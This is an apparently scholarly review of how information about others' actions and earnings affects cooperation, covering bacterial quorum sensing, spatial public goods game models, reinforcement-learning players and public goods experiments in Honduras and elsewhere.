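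In a longer experiment, Bruger started 12 populations from sensing cells and 12 from constant producers, and grew them on casein for 2,000 generations. Defectors evolved in both groups and took over every population of constant producers, although faintly luminous cells later appeared in two. Eleven of the 12 sensing populations still contained luminous cooperators at the end, with defectors averaging 46 per cent. Bruger, Synder and colleagues (2021), in *Quorum sensing provides a molecular mechanism for evolution*, report that many sensing populations evolved dimmer cells that also made less enzyme. In the cells Bruger tested, enzyme beyond a certain level added little to growth, so the dimmer cells could avoid much of the burden of making it without losing most of the benefit.

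Sensing gives weaker protection in *P. aeruginosa*. Mutants that cannot detect the signal appear within 100 generations on casein and rise to 25 to 50 per cent of the population, according to *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions*. Allen and colleagues mixed such mutants with sensing cells in different proportions and measured enzyme production after six hours. When the share of sensing cells halved, each produced only about 36 per cent as much enzyme. In 40-hour competitions, the mutants exploited sensing cells most when sensing cells were common. A model fitted to these results predicts that the two types coexist even in a well-mixed population. The same model predicts that cooperators that always produced at the full rate would persist only where a single cell founds each group.

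## Players on lattices and networks who see only their neighbours

Players on a lattice or network keep the same neighbours, so adjacent cooperators keep benefiting from each other's contributions. This can help cooperation even if nobody reacts to what others do. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) derives the multiplication factor above which evolution favours cooperation on any network under weak selection. When players can also see and respond to each other, the outcome depends on what they see and how far they can see.

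### Contributing only where everyone is willing

Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, placed players on a square lattice with the same overlapping groups as in Hu and colleagues' model of bonuses. Each player belongs to five groups of five, which together include 12 other players. Perc and colleagues point out that shared groups in effect link players who are not neighbours. Contributing costs 1 per group, and players tend to copy neighbours who earn more in total.

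Conditional cooperators contribute to a group only if enough of its other members are willing to. The number they require ranges from zero to four, and those who require zero are ordinary cooperators. Every player except a defector counts as willing, no matter how many willing members it requires. Conditional cooperators decide separately for each group, so they may contribute to some of their five groups and not to others.

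Without conditional players, cooperators died out when the multiplication factor, r, was 3.748 or less. Szolnoki and Perc then added one conditional type at a time, with ordinary cooperators, defectors and the new type each starting on a third of the lattice. The higher the number of willing members the new type required, the lower the value of r at which cooperation survived. Players who required all four others to be willing eliminated the defectors even as r approached 1, where contributions create almost no value.

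A simple estimate explains the trend. Take a border between a block of one cooperative type and a block of defectors, with a single step in it, and compare the two players who face each other across the step. The cooperator's five groups contain one, two, three, four and five willing members, and the defector's contain none, one, two, three and four. Their total payoffs are then:

| Willing others required | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Cooperator ahead when r exceeds |
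|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3r − 5 | 2r | 5 |
| 1 | 2.8r − 4 | 1.8r | 4 |
| 2 | 2.4r − 3 | 1.4r | 3 |
| 3 | 1.8r − 2 | 0.8r | 2 |
| 4 | r − 1 | 0 | 1 |

The estimated critical factor is 5 minus the number required. For ordinary cooperators this is well above the simulated value of 3.748, because the estimate considers only one of the ways a border can move. It does show why the most cautious type is different, since that type never contributes to a group with a defector in it. Once only the most cautious type and defectors are left, defectors earn nothing.

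In simulations at r = 1.05, almost nobody contributed at first. If half the players are cautious and placed at random, a cautious player finds all four others willing in only one group out of 16. As patches of cautious players formed, those inside began to contribute. Those at the edge contributed to groups that faced inwards but not to groups with defectors. They surrounded the defectors, whom Szolnoki and Perc describe as quarantined in bubbles.

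The payoffs explain why the bubbles shrink. On a straight border, a cautious player at the edge belongs to one group without defectors and earns r − 1, or 0.05. At the level of randomness in these simulations, its strategy then has a 52.5 per cent chance of replacing a neighbouring defector's when the two are compared. A lone defector is more likely to be replaced, because each of its four neighbours belongs to three such groups and earns 0.15.

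When all the types started together at a very low r, the defectors quickly displaced the less cautious cooperators. Those cooperators had been displacing the most cautious type, so once they were gone, the most cautious type could displace the defectors. At r = 4.5, the other cooperative types could also survive against defectors. Once the defectors were gone, everyone contributed and earned the same, so the shares of the remaining types drifted at random.

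### What the lattice adds, and what visible willingness adds

Szolnoki and Perc argue that this mechanism needs a structured population. In a well-mixed one, they say, the most cautious players would almost always have a defector in their group and so would practically never contribute. That holds for large groups, but the replicator equation gives a different result for random groups of five. If a share x of the population is of the most cautious type and the rest defect, a cautious player has four cautious co-players with probability x⁴ and then earns r − 1. Defectors always earn nothing. The cautious players' advantage is therefore (r − 1)x⁴, which is positive at every share above zero:

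all defect ○ ———→ ———→ ———→ ● all cautious

The lattice makes this advantage large enough to matter. With r = 1.05 and 20 per cent cautious players, the advantage is 0.00008 in random groups, which chance would easily outweigh in a finite population. At a straight border on the lattice, it is 0.05, or 625 times as large, because cautious players there are next to each other.

Visible willingness matters even more. Unlike the strict reciprocators in repeated games, players in this model know whether a defector is present before they contribute. The model also assumes that players lose no payoff by seeing or showing willingness, and that defectors cannot appear willing.

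If all defectors could pose as cooperators, like the liars in the signalling game, the cautious cooperators would contribute to every group, and cooperation would again need a multiplication factor above 3.748.

Even without liars, a player counted as willing in this model may not contribute. In a group with one defector, three players who each require three willing others, and one who requires four, the first three contribute because they count the fourth as willing. The fourth finds only three willing others, so it does not contribute, but it still takes its share of the pool, like the defector. Szolnoki and Perc also tested a stricter rule under which players count only those who are no more cautious than themselves. Under that rule, nobody in this group would contribute. The model's final outcomes were the same under both rules.

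The information also has to be local, as in the repeated games. If the cautious players required everyone in the population to be willing, one defector anywhere would stop all contributions, and selection could not remove the defector because both strategies would earn nothing. If they required only a large majority of the population to be willing, they would contribute to groups containing defectors, as in the ordinary game.

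### Copying people who live elsewhere

In these models, researchers use "information" to mean what other players do, which conditional cooperators observe, or what others earn, which players need to know to imitate success. It can also mean the range of people a player can copy. Each of these can be local or global, and widening one has different effects from widening another.

*Shall we turn off the media?* (Aydin, Biondo and colleagues, 2019) changed whom players could copy. It simulated a prisoner's dilemma among 30 players on a ring, each playing only with its two neighbours. At every step, one player reconsidered its strategy, comparing itself with a random player anywhere on the ring with probability p and otherwise with its two neighbours.

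Under strong selection, the probability that a lone cooperator would take over fell quickly towards zero as p rose. At the strongest setting, a takeover was almost impossible once p exceeded 0.4. Under moderate selection, the probability fell more slowly. Under very weak selection, it rose to a peak at around p = 0.3 and then fell.

Aydin and colleagues describe two opposing effects of comparing players with distant players instead of neighbours. A defector profits from a neighbouring cooperator, which gives it an advantage when the two are compared, and distant comparison removes this advantage. But a defector who copies a distant cooperator usually becomes a cooperator surrounded by defectors, and this breaks up the clusters on which cooperators depend. In their simulations, the second effect was generally stronger.

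The study is preliminary. The researchers wrote it in 72 hours for a workshop and promised an extended version, but none seems to have appeared. Its clearest result is the harm under moderate and strong selection. The hump under very weak selection probably has little to do with cooperation, because it also appeared when payoffs had no influence.

The copying rule is a more likely cause of the hump. When payoffs don't matter, a player switches with probability one half if one or both neighbours use the other strategy. A lone cooperator can therefore convert either of its two neighbours, but disappears only if it switches itself. On a ring of 30 players who compare themselves only with neighbours, this gives it a 1/16 chance of taking over, and a lone defector has the same chance. The researchers compared their results with the usual benchmark of one divided by the population size, here 1/30.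 *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026) gives that benchmark for a randomly placed cooperator when payoffs have no effect, but it does not fit this copying rule.

The ratio of cooperators' takeovers to defectors' takeovers avoids the problem. Under moderate selection, this ratio fell as p rose. Under very weak selection it moved up and down, but chance alone would shift such a ratio by about 17 per cent with 1,000 runs and a takeover probability near 1/16.

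Choi (2008), in *Play locally, learn globally*, reports the opposite result for a public goods game in separate groups. Players could play within a fixed group or with partners from the whole population, and could learn from their own partners or from anyone. Cooperation did best when players played locally and learned globally. According to Choi, this combination keeps the groups different from each other, so most cooperators are in groups made up mainly of cooperators. Neither local play with local learning nor global play with global learning did much for cooperation.

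The two results differ because local comparison shows players different things in separate groups and on a ring. All members of a separate group share one pool, so any defector earns more than any cooperator in it, and players who learn only from their group-mates never see cooperation do better. On a ring, neighbours have partly different partners, so a cooperator inside a cluster can earn more than a nearby defector. Global comparison lets players in separate groups see that cooperative groups do well, but on a ring it mainly scatters cooperators.

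Stark and Behrens (2009), in *An evolutionary edge of knowing less*, identify conditions under which cooperation survives if imitators have a narrow span of information but ends if they have a wide one. Boncinelli (2011), in *Global vs. Local Information in (Anti-)Coordination Problems with Imitators*, finds that in the long run global information is better than local information when players' choices only benefit others, and worse when they only harm others. If players' choices also affect themselves directly, it is generally uncertain which is better. This is the case in public goods games, where contributors help others but bear a cost themselves.

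### Seeing more of what others earn

In *Intergroup information exchange drives cooperation in the public goods game*, Gracia-Lázaro, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2014) kept fixed how players chose whom to copy and varied how much of that person's earnings they could see. They simulated 1,000 players in 1,000 groups of ten, with each player in two to 32 groups. To update its strategy, a player picked one of its groups and compared its earnings with those of a random member. A parameter set how much both players' earnings from other groups counted in the comparison.

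When other groups were given full weight, cooperation appeared once the multiplication factor r exceeded about 9. The threshold was about 7 if cooperators divided one fixed contribution among all their groups instead of contributing in full to each. Giving other groups less weight raised both thresholds. With zero weight, cooperation never appeared, even at r = 25.

At that factor, a contribution of 1 returns 2.5 to the contributor, so players who thought about their own earnings would all contribute. Imitators do not contribute, because they see only that defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group, as in Choi's separate groups with local learning.

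In *The self-organizing impact of averaged payoffs on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2021) likewise let players copy only their neighbours, but gave them better evidence of how well a strategy works. In their pairwise game, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. A player deciding whether to copy a neighbour considers both that neighbour's payoff and the average payoff of others who use the neighbour's strategy. The player ignores others who share its own strategy, because the average is meant to measure how well the alternative works.

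In the standard version on a square lattice, cooperators died out once T exceeded 1.036. When players relied almost entirely on the average among the 12 players within two steps of them, cooperators survived up to a T of about 1.5.

Averages help cooperation because they include defectors who have no cooperators left to exploit. A single defector among cooperators earns 4T, while each of its neighbours earns 3, so its neighbours are tempted to copy it. If defection spreads, the defectors inside the new cluster earn nothing and lower defectors' average payoff. Defection therefore remains attractive only while it is rare, and the population settles into a mixture. Surveying a larger area helped cooperation, but the gain levelled off, and surveying 180 players helped almost as much as surveying 3,000.

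On the lattice, sampling players at random from the whole population worked better than a local survey of the same size. In one example, with T = 1.3, 12 sampled players and equal weight on the average and the neighbour's own payoff, the local survey led to full defection, while the random sample led to stable cooperation. Sampling about six players was as useful as sampling many more. On a random network where everyone had four neighbours, local and random samples gave similar results, and cooperators could survive even at T = 2.

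Global information thus helped cooperation in the averaging model but mostly harmed it on the ring, where players can also copy the strategies of distant players. This copying can bring cooperation to places where it cannot survive. In the averaging model, distant players provide only information, and a defector can become a cooperator only by copying a cooperating neighbour.

### Copying whatever is common

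People often see what others do without knowing what they earn, so they cannot copy whoever earns more. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) suggests that networks may stop helping cooperators in the repeated game when players ignore their neighbours' payoffs. Players without payoff information can still copy a behaviour because it is common.

*How can social herding enhance cooperation?* (Schweitzer, Mavrodiev and Tessone, 2012) combines herding with self-interest. Each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours and sees how many of them cooperate. Self-interest always favours defection. Herding, which has a weight ζ between 0 and 1, makes a player more likely to cooperate as more of these neighbours cooperate.

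If the response to that number is linear, so that a player who sees one cooperator in four cooperates with probability one quarter, herding cannot sustain cooperation. With random partners, the share of cooperators shrinks at the rate 1 − ζ. A high weight on herding only slows the decline, because herding alone does not change the average share.

A nonlinear response can stop the decline. Schweitzer and colleagues kept the linear probabilities except where a player sees two cooperators and two defectors. With probability a, herding then leads the player to cooperate. For random partners their equation becomes

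dx/dt = 3ζ(2a − 1)x²(1 − x)² − (1 − ζ)x.

If a is one half, the first term disappears and cooperation dies out. If a is 0.8 and the weight on herding is 0.85, cooperation grows from any share between about 13 and 59 per cent:

all defect ● ←— ○ ———→ ● ←——— all cooperate

The diagram has no circle at full cooperation because self-interest keeps turning some cooperators into defectors even there.

Schweitzer and colleagues say that herding attaches no value to either strategy. Their transition rules imply otherwise. In an evenly split group, a defector switches with probability a and a cooperator with probability 1 − a, so ties favour cooperation whenever a exceeds one half. If both switched with probability a, the first term would carry an additional factor of 1 − 2x, and cooperators could never be a stable majority. With a at 0.8, the two rules give these outcomes besides full defection:

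| Weight on herding | Ties favour cooperation | Ties favour switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 59% cooperators, from any start above 13% | none |
| 0.95 | 81% cooperators, from any start above 3% | 40% cooperators, from any start above 3% |

Nonlinear herding can therefore sustain some cooperation without favouring it, but the cooperative majorities in the paper depend on how players settle ties.

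The same responses promote cooperation better when players have only local information. In lattice simulations, a small cluster of cooperators spread through a population of defectors when herding was strong enough, leaving only small, shifting groups of defectors. On a large lattice, even a tiny initial share of cooperators was enough, because a large enough cluster would form somewhere by chance, whereas with random partners the whole population has to start above the tipping share. Herding needed a heavy weight in both cases. In the lattice simulations, only defection remained below a weight of about 0.7, and cooperators became a majority only above 0.8.

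### Players who learn by trial and error

Players can also use what they see without copying anyone. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, asked how much information such players need. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a player learns from its own experience which actions bring rewards. The player keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation it can recognise. In this model the situation is the number of neighbours who cooperated, so a player with three neighbours distinguishes four situations and one with 12 distinguishes 13.

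The simulations placed 2,500 players on a square lattice, each with one to 12 neighbours. In every round, each player took the action with the higher estimated value, or a random action 1 per cent of the time. It then updated its estimate for that action using its payoff and the value of the situation it had reached. The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 1, while a defector facing a cooperator earned 1.1 and the cooperator lost 0.1. Players gave later payoffs substantial weight. Each run lasted two million rounds.

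Cooperation was highest when players had three neighbours, except in a scale-free network, where it was highest among players with four. Even with three neighbours, players typically cooperated for about six rounds in a row and then defected for about 15, which suggests that they cooperated a little under a third of the time.

The learners became conditional cooperators, more inclined to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, though no one had given them such a rule. Ku and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between having enough information to recognise a chance for reciprocity and being able to learn from it. With one neighbour, players settled on defection and cooperated only through random exploration. With 12, they encountered the more cooperative situations too rarely to learn what to do in them. They switched often between cooperating and defecting, and usually cooperated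 for only one round at a time.

The effects of learning speed support this explanation. Faster learning reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods, where players had plenty of experience and gained nothing by forgetting it sooner, but increased it in large neighbourhoods, where experience was scarce. The peak remained at every setting that allowed appreciable cooperation. When players gave too little weight to the future, cooperation was negligible at every neighbourhood size.

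Ku and colleagues also reproduce the peak with a calculation that uses the preferences players learned in the simulations. The calculation shows how those preferences lead to the observed level of cooperation, but not why players learn them.

The design cannot isolate the effect of information, because a larger neighbourhood also means more partners to play with. Payoffs are averages over all neighbours, so in a large neighbourhood one player's defection lowers each neighbour's payoff less and gives it less reason to respond. The number of neighbours also affects how many relationships are mutual. As Ku and colleagues describe the lattice, a player with fewer than five neighbours draws them at random from the four nearest players, who may not draw it in return. A quarter of relationships would be mutual with one neighbour each, three quarters with three, and all of them with four. The larger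 share of mutual relationships may explain part of the rise from one neighbour to three, because a player can hardly learn reciprocity with someone whose payoff it doesn't affect.

Links in the scale-free network are mutual, but the comparison there is between players in the same population. The best-connected players hardly ever cooperated, whereas in earlier models of imitation they did the most to sustain cooperation. These players had more information, but they also had more partners and a different position in the network. A cleaner test would give every player four partners and vary how many of them each player can see.

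Even rough information can be useful to learners in public goods games. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a lattice model in which players observe only how the numbers of cooperators and defectors around them compare. Cooperation appeared at a much lower multiplication factor than when players imitated more successful neighbours. This threshold was lower still when players could also stay out of the game, although cooperation then did not rise steadily with the multiplication factor. The comparison keeps each player's learning table small however large the group is, which avoids the problem that Ku and colleagues found in large neighbourhoods.

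In another model in the review, learners played in overlapping groups and took their surroundings into account. As the multiplication factor rose, cooperation jumped twice, from none to a moderate level and then to a high one. Cooperators and defectors formed a chessboard pattern, which helped cause the first jump but hindered the second. Zheng and colleagues note that most studies of learners in public goods games give players no information about others, only a record of their own last actions. They also cite work on the prisoner's dilemma in which spatial structure helped learners only if they played and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods.

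In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) let players learn where to go instead of whether to contribute. Their 448 cooperators and 192 defectors kept their strategies and moved around a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produced a resource that everyone consumed and that spread slowly between patches. Players could see the resource level and crowding on their own patch and the two beside it, but not who was cooperating.

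When only cooperators learned, they gathered where the resource was plentiful, and total welfare was 20 per cent lower than when everyone moved at random. When both types learned at the same speed, the loss was 10 per cent. Production did not depend on where cooperators stood, so gathering increased crowding and brought little benefit. Zhang and Zhao recovered much of the loss by penalising players, while they learned, for the crowding they caused others.

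## What people do when they see how much others contribute

Bistable models predict that groups with slightly different starting levels of cooperation can end up with very different levels. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports such a divergence among 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Laboratory experiments that vary what players see help show whether feedback could have caused it.

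### Ten rounds in 134 villages

In each village, the researchers randomly assigned 15 to 20 people to groups of five, which stayed the same for ten rounds. In every round, each player received 12 lempiras and chose how much to put into a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the group. Each lempira returned 0.40 to the person who contributed it, whatever the others did, so the game had no payoff feedback. The stakes were high, since people earned between 98 and 290 lempiras in a region where a day's cash income is about 50.

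Players made their choices on tablets that showed the group as five avatars. They knew the others came from their village, but not who they were or how many rounds there would be. After each round they saw the group's result and their own earnings. This local information feedback was enough to work out what the other four had contributed on average.

Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, while the differences between players grew. The number of players contributing at least 6 lempiras fell from 1,527 to 1,250, and the number contributing nothing rose from 165 to 224. The number contributing all 12 hardly changed (223 to 227).

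### High and low paths

Papamichalis and colleagues used several methods to identify two paths. A clustering algorithm sorted players by their ten-round histories, and two clusters, of 1,826 and 765 players, fitted better than three or more, though the measure of fit cannot compare two clusters with one. They also used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each player is in one of two unobserved states and estimates how often players switch. Players contributed an average of 4.1 lempiras in the low state and 9.1 in the high state, and at least 97 per cent of players stayed in the same state from one round to the next.

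The paths also appeared early. A prediction based only on a player's own first three contributions distinguished a high finisher from a low finisher 83 per cent of the time.

Contributions fell more often than they recovered. Of the players who started by contributing at least 6 lempiras, 31 per cent finished below that level, whereas only 18 per cent of those who started below it finished above. In the hidden Markov model, players left the high state in 2.6 per cent of rounds and the low state in 0.9 per cent. Papamichalis and colleagues conclude that it is easier to prevent a decline than to reverse one.

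This asymmetry is less clear from round to round. High contributors dropped below 6 lempiras 19.5 per cent of the time, and low contributors rose above it 18.5 per cent of the time. In a second hidden Markov model, in the paper's appendix, rises were more common than drops, with 24.1 per cent of low contributors rising and 16.5 per cent of high contributors dropping. Overall, 43 per cent of players crossed the 6-lempira line at least twice.

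Lasting differences between individuals do not make a group bistable. If all players switched between high and low contributions at the observed round-to-round rates, regardless of what others did, the share of high contributors would approach 49 per cent whatever its starting value. The actual share fell from 59 to 48 per cent.

### The 60 per cent threshold

The researchers looked for a tipping point in the share of a village's players who contributed more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round. Villages were equally likely to finish with high or low contributions when this share was about 60 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 55 to 64), and the probability of finishing high rose steeply around that point.

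The tipping shares in the models arise because players affect each other, but this threshold describes whole villages. Most villages had three or four groups, and players saw only their own group's results, so high contributors could not have influenced most of the other players in their village during the game.

Individual habits alone could put the threshold near 60 per cent. Across the experiment, 69 per cent of players who started as high contributors finished that way, and 18 per cent of those who started as low contributors became high contributors. If these rates applied in every village, a village would have to start with 62 per cent high contributors to finish with 50 per cent. Influence between players should make the change around the threshold more abrupt than habits alone would, but the paper does not test this.

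The figure of 5.75 lempiras comes from the average change in a player's contribution from one round to the next. Contributions below this level tended to rise, and those above it tended to fall. Papamichalis and colleagues call it a tipping point, but contributions move away from a tipping point, not towards it:

observed: contribute 0 ———→ ● ←——— contribute 12

tipping point: contribute 0 ←——— ○ ———→ contribute 12

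The observed pattern would arise even if each player's contributions only varied around a habitual level, because someone who has just given an unusually large amount will usually give less next time.

The researchers' theory is that players first approach a common level and then split. In their model, people value money, enjoy giving, and dislike contributing the same amount as the rest of their group did in the previous round. If d is the strength of a player's enjoyment of giving, the common level in lempiras is

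(0.5d/(1 − r/n))²,

where 1 − r/n is 0.6 in this game. A strong enough dislike of matching the group makes players on either side of this level better off than those at it, so the population splits. However, the researchers' own estimates put this dislike at or near zero for almost everyone, and at zero the model predicts no split.

Differences in how much people enjoy giving could explain the two paths instead. The middle half of the estimates of d runs from 1.9 to 3.4, and the formula gives a contribution of 2.5 lempiras at the low end and 8.0 lempiras at the high end.

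### How closely players followed their group

Papamichalis and colleagues report that players responded almost one for one to the average of their four co-players in the previous round. The estimate depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Change in contribution per extra lempira from co-players |
|---|---|
| Instrument: co-players' average two rounds earlier | 1.01 |
| Comparison of each player with their own average | 0.75 |
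| Mixed model with personal and village characteristics | 0.00 |
| Instrument: group make-up and trends in other villages | between −0.14 and 0.90 |

An instrument is a variable researchers use to isolate the part of a cause that is free of other influences. The first instrument, co-players' contributions two rounds ago, is valid only if it affects a player's current contribution solely through co-players' contributions one round ago. But co-players' contributions two rounds ago may also have affected what the player gave one round ago, and people tend to repeat their own contributions. In another test, players' contributions were correlated with those of their co-players in the same round, which they could not yet see, so something other than a response to the group also affected contributions.

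An average near zero could result from opposite reactions that cancel out. The researchers classify 48 per cent of players as conditional cooperators, who gave about 0.34 lempiras more for each extra lempira their co-players gave. Another 40 per cent, labelled "other", gave about 0.37 lempiras less for each extra lempira. About 9 per cent were free riders, and 3 per cent had the hump-shaped response that Otsubo and colleagues modelled. Chance probably exaggerates the differences between the groups, because the researchers sorted players by their responses in the same game.

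Groups can have two stable levels of contribution, with a tipping point between them, only if players' contributions rise more than one for one with those of their group over part of the range. A response can be strong and still not meet this condition. If contributions rise in a straight line and by less than one for one, every group of similar players moves toward the same level. If they rise exactly one for one, each group stays near where it started. The researchers found a smooth response without strong curvature.

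They also fitted an imitation model to the changes between the first round and the last, in which players are either high or low contributors and copy each other, with a fixed advantage for one of the two behaviours. In the best fit, low contribution has the advantage. When a high and a low contributor compare themselves, the fitted chance of switching is 56 per cent for the high contributor and 44 per cent for the low one.

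| First round to last | Observed | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| High to high | 69% | 64% |
| High to low | 31% | 36% |
| Low to high | 18% | 35% |
| Low to low | 82% | 65% |

The model reproduces the falls fairly well but predicts almost twice as many recoveries as occurred. As in the game without feedback, low contributors have the same advantage however many there are, so there is no share of low contributors at which the outcome tips.

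The divergence in Honduras seems to come mainly from differences between individuals. In the mixed model, the variance in baseline contributions was 4.46 between players, 0.33 between villages and zero between groups, even though players could respond only to the contributions of their own group members. Every group received feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether the same two paths would have appeared without it.

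### Changing what players are told

*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) included groups without feedback. Its 616 participants in Lausanne, mostly students, played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. The multiplication factor was 1.6, so players got back 0.40 for each unit they contributed, as in Honduras. After each round, players saw their group's contributions, their own earnings, both or neither.

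| What players saw | Groups | Decline per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| both | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

Giving fell from 47 to 29 per cent of the endowment among players who saw only contributions, and from 49 to 18 per cent among those who saw only their earnings. Showing players their earnings as well as contributions made giving fall faster than showing contributions alone, even though players could already have worked out their earnings from the contributions.

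Burton-Chellew and Guérin's estimate is too imprecise to support their claim that seeing contributions has a negligible effect. Compared with having no information, seeing contributions may have slowed their decline by about half a point per round or sped it up by more than two. However, there is no sign that it sustained cooperation on average.

Groups could still be moving in opposite directions without the average showing it. Among groups that saw only contributions, 17 per cent ended with higher contributions than they started with, compared with 2 per cent of those that saw only earnings. Testing for bistability requires checking whether groups spread further apart when they see contributions than when they see nothing, since groups without feedback can differ only because of who happens to be in them.

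Bigoni and Suetens (2012), in *Feedback and dynamics in public good experiments*, also found that players contributed less when they saw individual earnings than when they saw individual contributions. Some players could choose which to see. Players inclined to make large contributions more often asked to see contributions, and more often imitated the highest contributor. An earlier version of the study, *Ignorance is not always Bliss*, reports that contributions declined more slowly when players received individual information in addition to group totals. The level of detail in the feedback may therefore matter, as well as whether it covers earnings or contributions.

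Information about earnings can lower contributions in two ways. Players can learn from their own results, and if they see what their group-mates earn, they can also copy the highest earner, who is always the lowest contributor. Players in Lausanne never saw what others earned, so they could learn only in the first way. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, found that more information about a player's own payoffs also reduced long-run cooperation in a competitive game.

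Knowing who the others are can also reduce contributions. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* describes a one-round game in Namibian villages. Some players knew which three people were in their group, while others knew only that their three partners were among the 11 other people in the room. All contributions stayed private, and players who knew who their partners were gave less. Because there was only one round, they were not reacting to anything their partners had done in the game.

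Other information can raise contributions. Fellner-Röhling, Kröger and Seki (2021), in *Information Regime Changes and Path Dependence*, studied 27 groups of six students in Jena, Germany. In each group, three members' contributions were worth three times as much to others as those of the other three. Everyone saw a list of past contributions. Some groups did not know that members differed, some knew, and some could also see which kind of member had made each contribution.

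| What groups knew in the first 15 rounds | High-value members gave | Low-value members gave |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about differences | 43% | 42% |
| that members differed | 50% | 59% |
| who made which kind of contribution | 62% | 50% |

The researchers then swapped the last two conditions for another 15 rounds. Groups that had been able to identify high-value contributions kept the more efficient pattern after losing that information. Groups that gained the information kept their old pattern at first, with low-value members giving more, and began to reverse it only near the end. A group's history therefore affected its behavior, but the less efficient pattern was at least partly temporary, so these groups do not provide clear evidence of two stable norms. There were also only nine groups in each condition.

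Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed 24 people at a time on one of five networks, ranging from separate, tightly knit groups to a random network. The type of network had no significant effect on average contributions, although many models predict that clustering helps cooperation. When the researchers added artificial players who always gave everything or nothing, people generally behaved like conditional cooperators, but responding to neighbours was evidently not enough for clusters to reinforce cooperation.

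None of these experiments showed players the results of other groups, so they do not compare local with global information.

### Preference or learning

Conditional cooperation in people has two rival explanations. One is that people prefer to match what others give, out of fairness, and cut their contributions when others give less than they expected. The other is that people want to earn as much as possible but misunderstand the game, and contribute less as they learn how to earn more.

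The Honduran data cannot show whether players responded to their group's result or to their own earnings, because they saw both, and both rise when others give more. *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015) compared possible rules of behaviour across three versions of the game with different amounts of information. Under the learning rule, as the researchers describe it in PsyPost, players continue with a change if their earnings rise and reverse it if they fall. A player who follows this rule may keep contributing because others happened to give more at the same time. The rule helped explain decisions in all three versions, and conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of contributing were clearer.

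Games with computers provide some of the strongest evidence for learning. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's participants first played one round with computers that chose at random. Contributing could help nobody, but 82 per cent of people contributed, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of the endowment. The average in the first round with people was only slightly higher, at 47 per cent. When participants played with computers again at the end, contributions had fallen to between 27 and 35 per cent, and they had fallen most among those who had seen their earnings.

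The researchers also asked participants whether someone who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should consider what others contribute. Only 25 per cent correctly answered no. When asked about their motives, 54 per cent said they wanted to make as much money as possible and 28 per cent said they wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

People can learn from earnings alone. *Black box* experiments hide the game and show players only what they earn from each choice. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, players moved towards the choice that earned most even in groups of 12, or when contributions returned 0.80 per unit and mistakes cost little. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) compared 237 published games and found that contributions fell more slowly where players could learn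 less from their earnings about the effect of their own choices.

*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* tested whether players contribute out of confusion by telling some of them which strategy would earn them the most and which would earn the group the most. This had no statistically significant effect on what they contributed, how they said they would respond to others, or what they expected others to do. If most contributions were mistakes, telling players this should have reduced them.

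In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made participants answer every question in a quiz correctly before they could play. Afterwards, the researchers classified no more than 4 per cent as confused, and participants contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers. The researchers suggest that people may contribute when playing with computers because they are following a social norm, in which case these contributions are not necessarily mistakes.

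Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that 74 per cent of participants in one of these experiments still answered incorrectly when asked whether the best contribution depends on what others give. Some may have believed their choice could influence others in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, point out that there was no comparison group with a shorter quiz, so the low level of confusion may not be due to better instructions. In their *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

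The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations better than either alone. Learning best explains why redundant information about earnings speeds up the decline in contributions. It does not easily explain why telling people the most profitable strategy changes so little, or why people give more to humans than to computers. It also does not easily explain why as many Hondurans gave all 12 lempiras in the last round as in the first, at a net cost of 7.2 lempiras each time.

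Contributions can fall even when everyone understands the game, so a decline does not by itself show that players were confused. In *Cooperation over finite horizons* (first version 2006), Ambrus and Pathak show this for groups in which some players are selfish and others reciprocate. Selfish players contribute early to encourage the reciprocators, then stop as the end approaches and there is less left to gain. Changing expectations do not explain the whole decline either, according to *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020). Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite its finding that the apparent preference for matching others weakens with experience.

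### What each explanation predicts

If people match others' contributions exactly, groups that start by contributing 80 and 40 per cent of their endowments stay at those levels. If each person instead gives nine tenths of what the others gave, contributions in both groups decline towards zero, reaching 31 and 15 per cent by the tenth round. A small bias towards giving less can therefore erode early differences between groups that exact matching would preserve.

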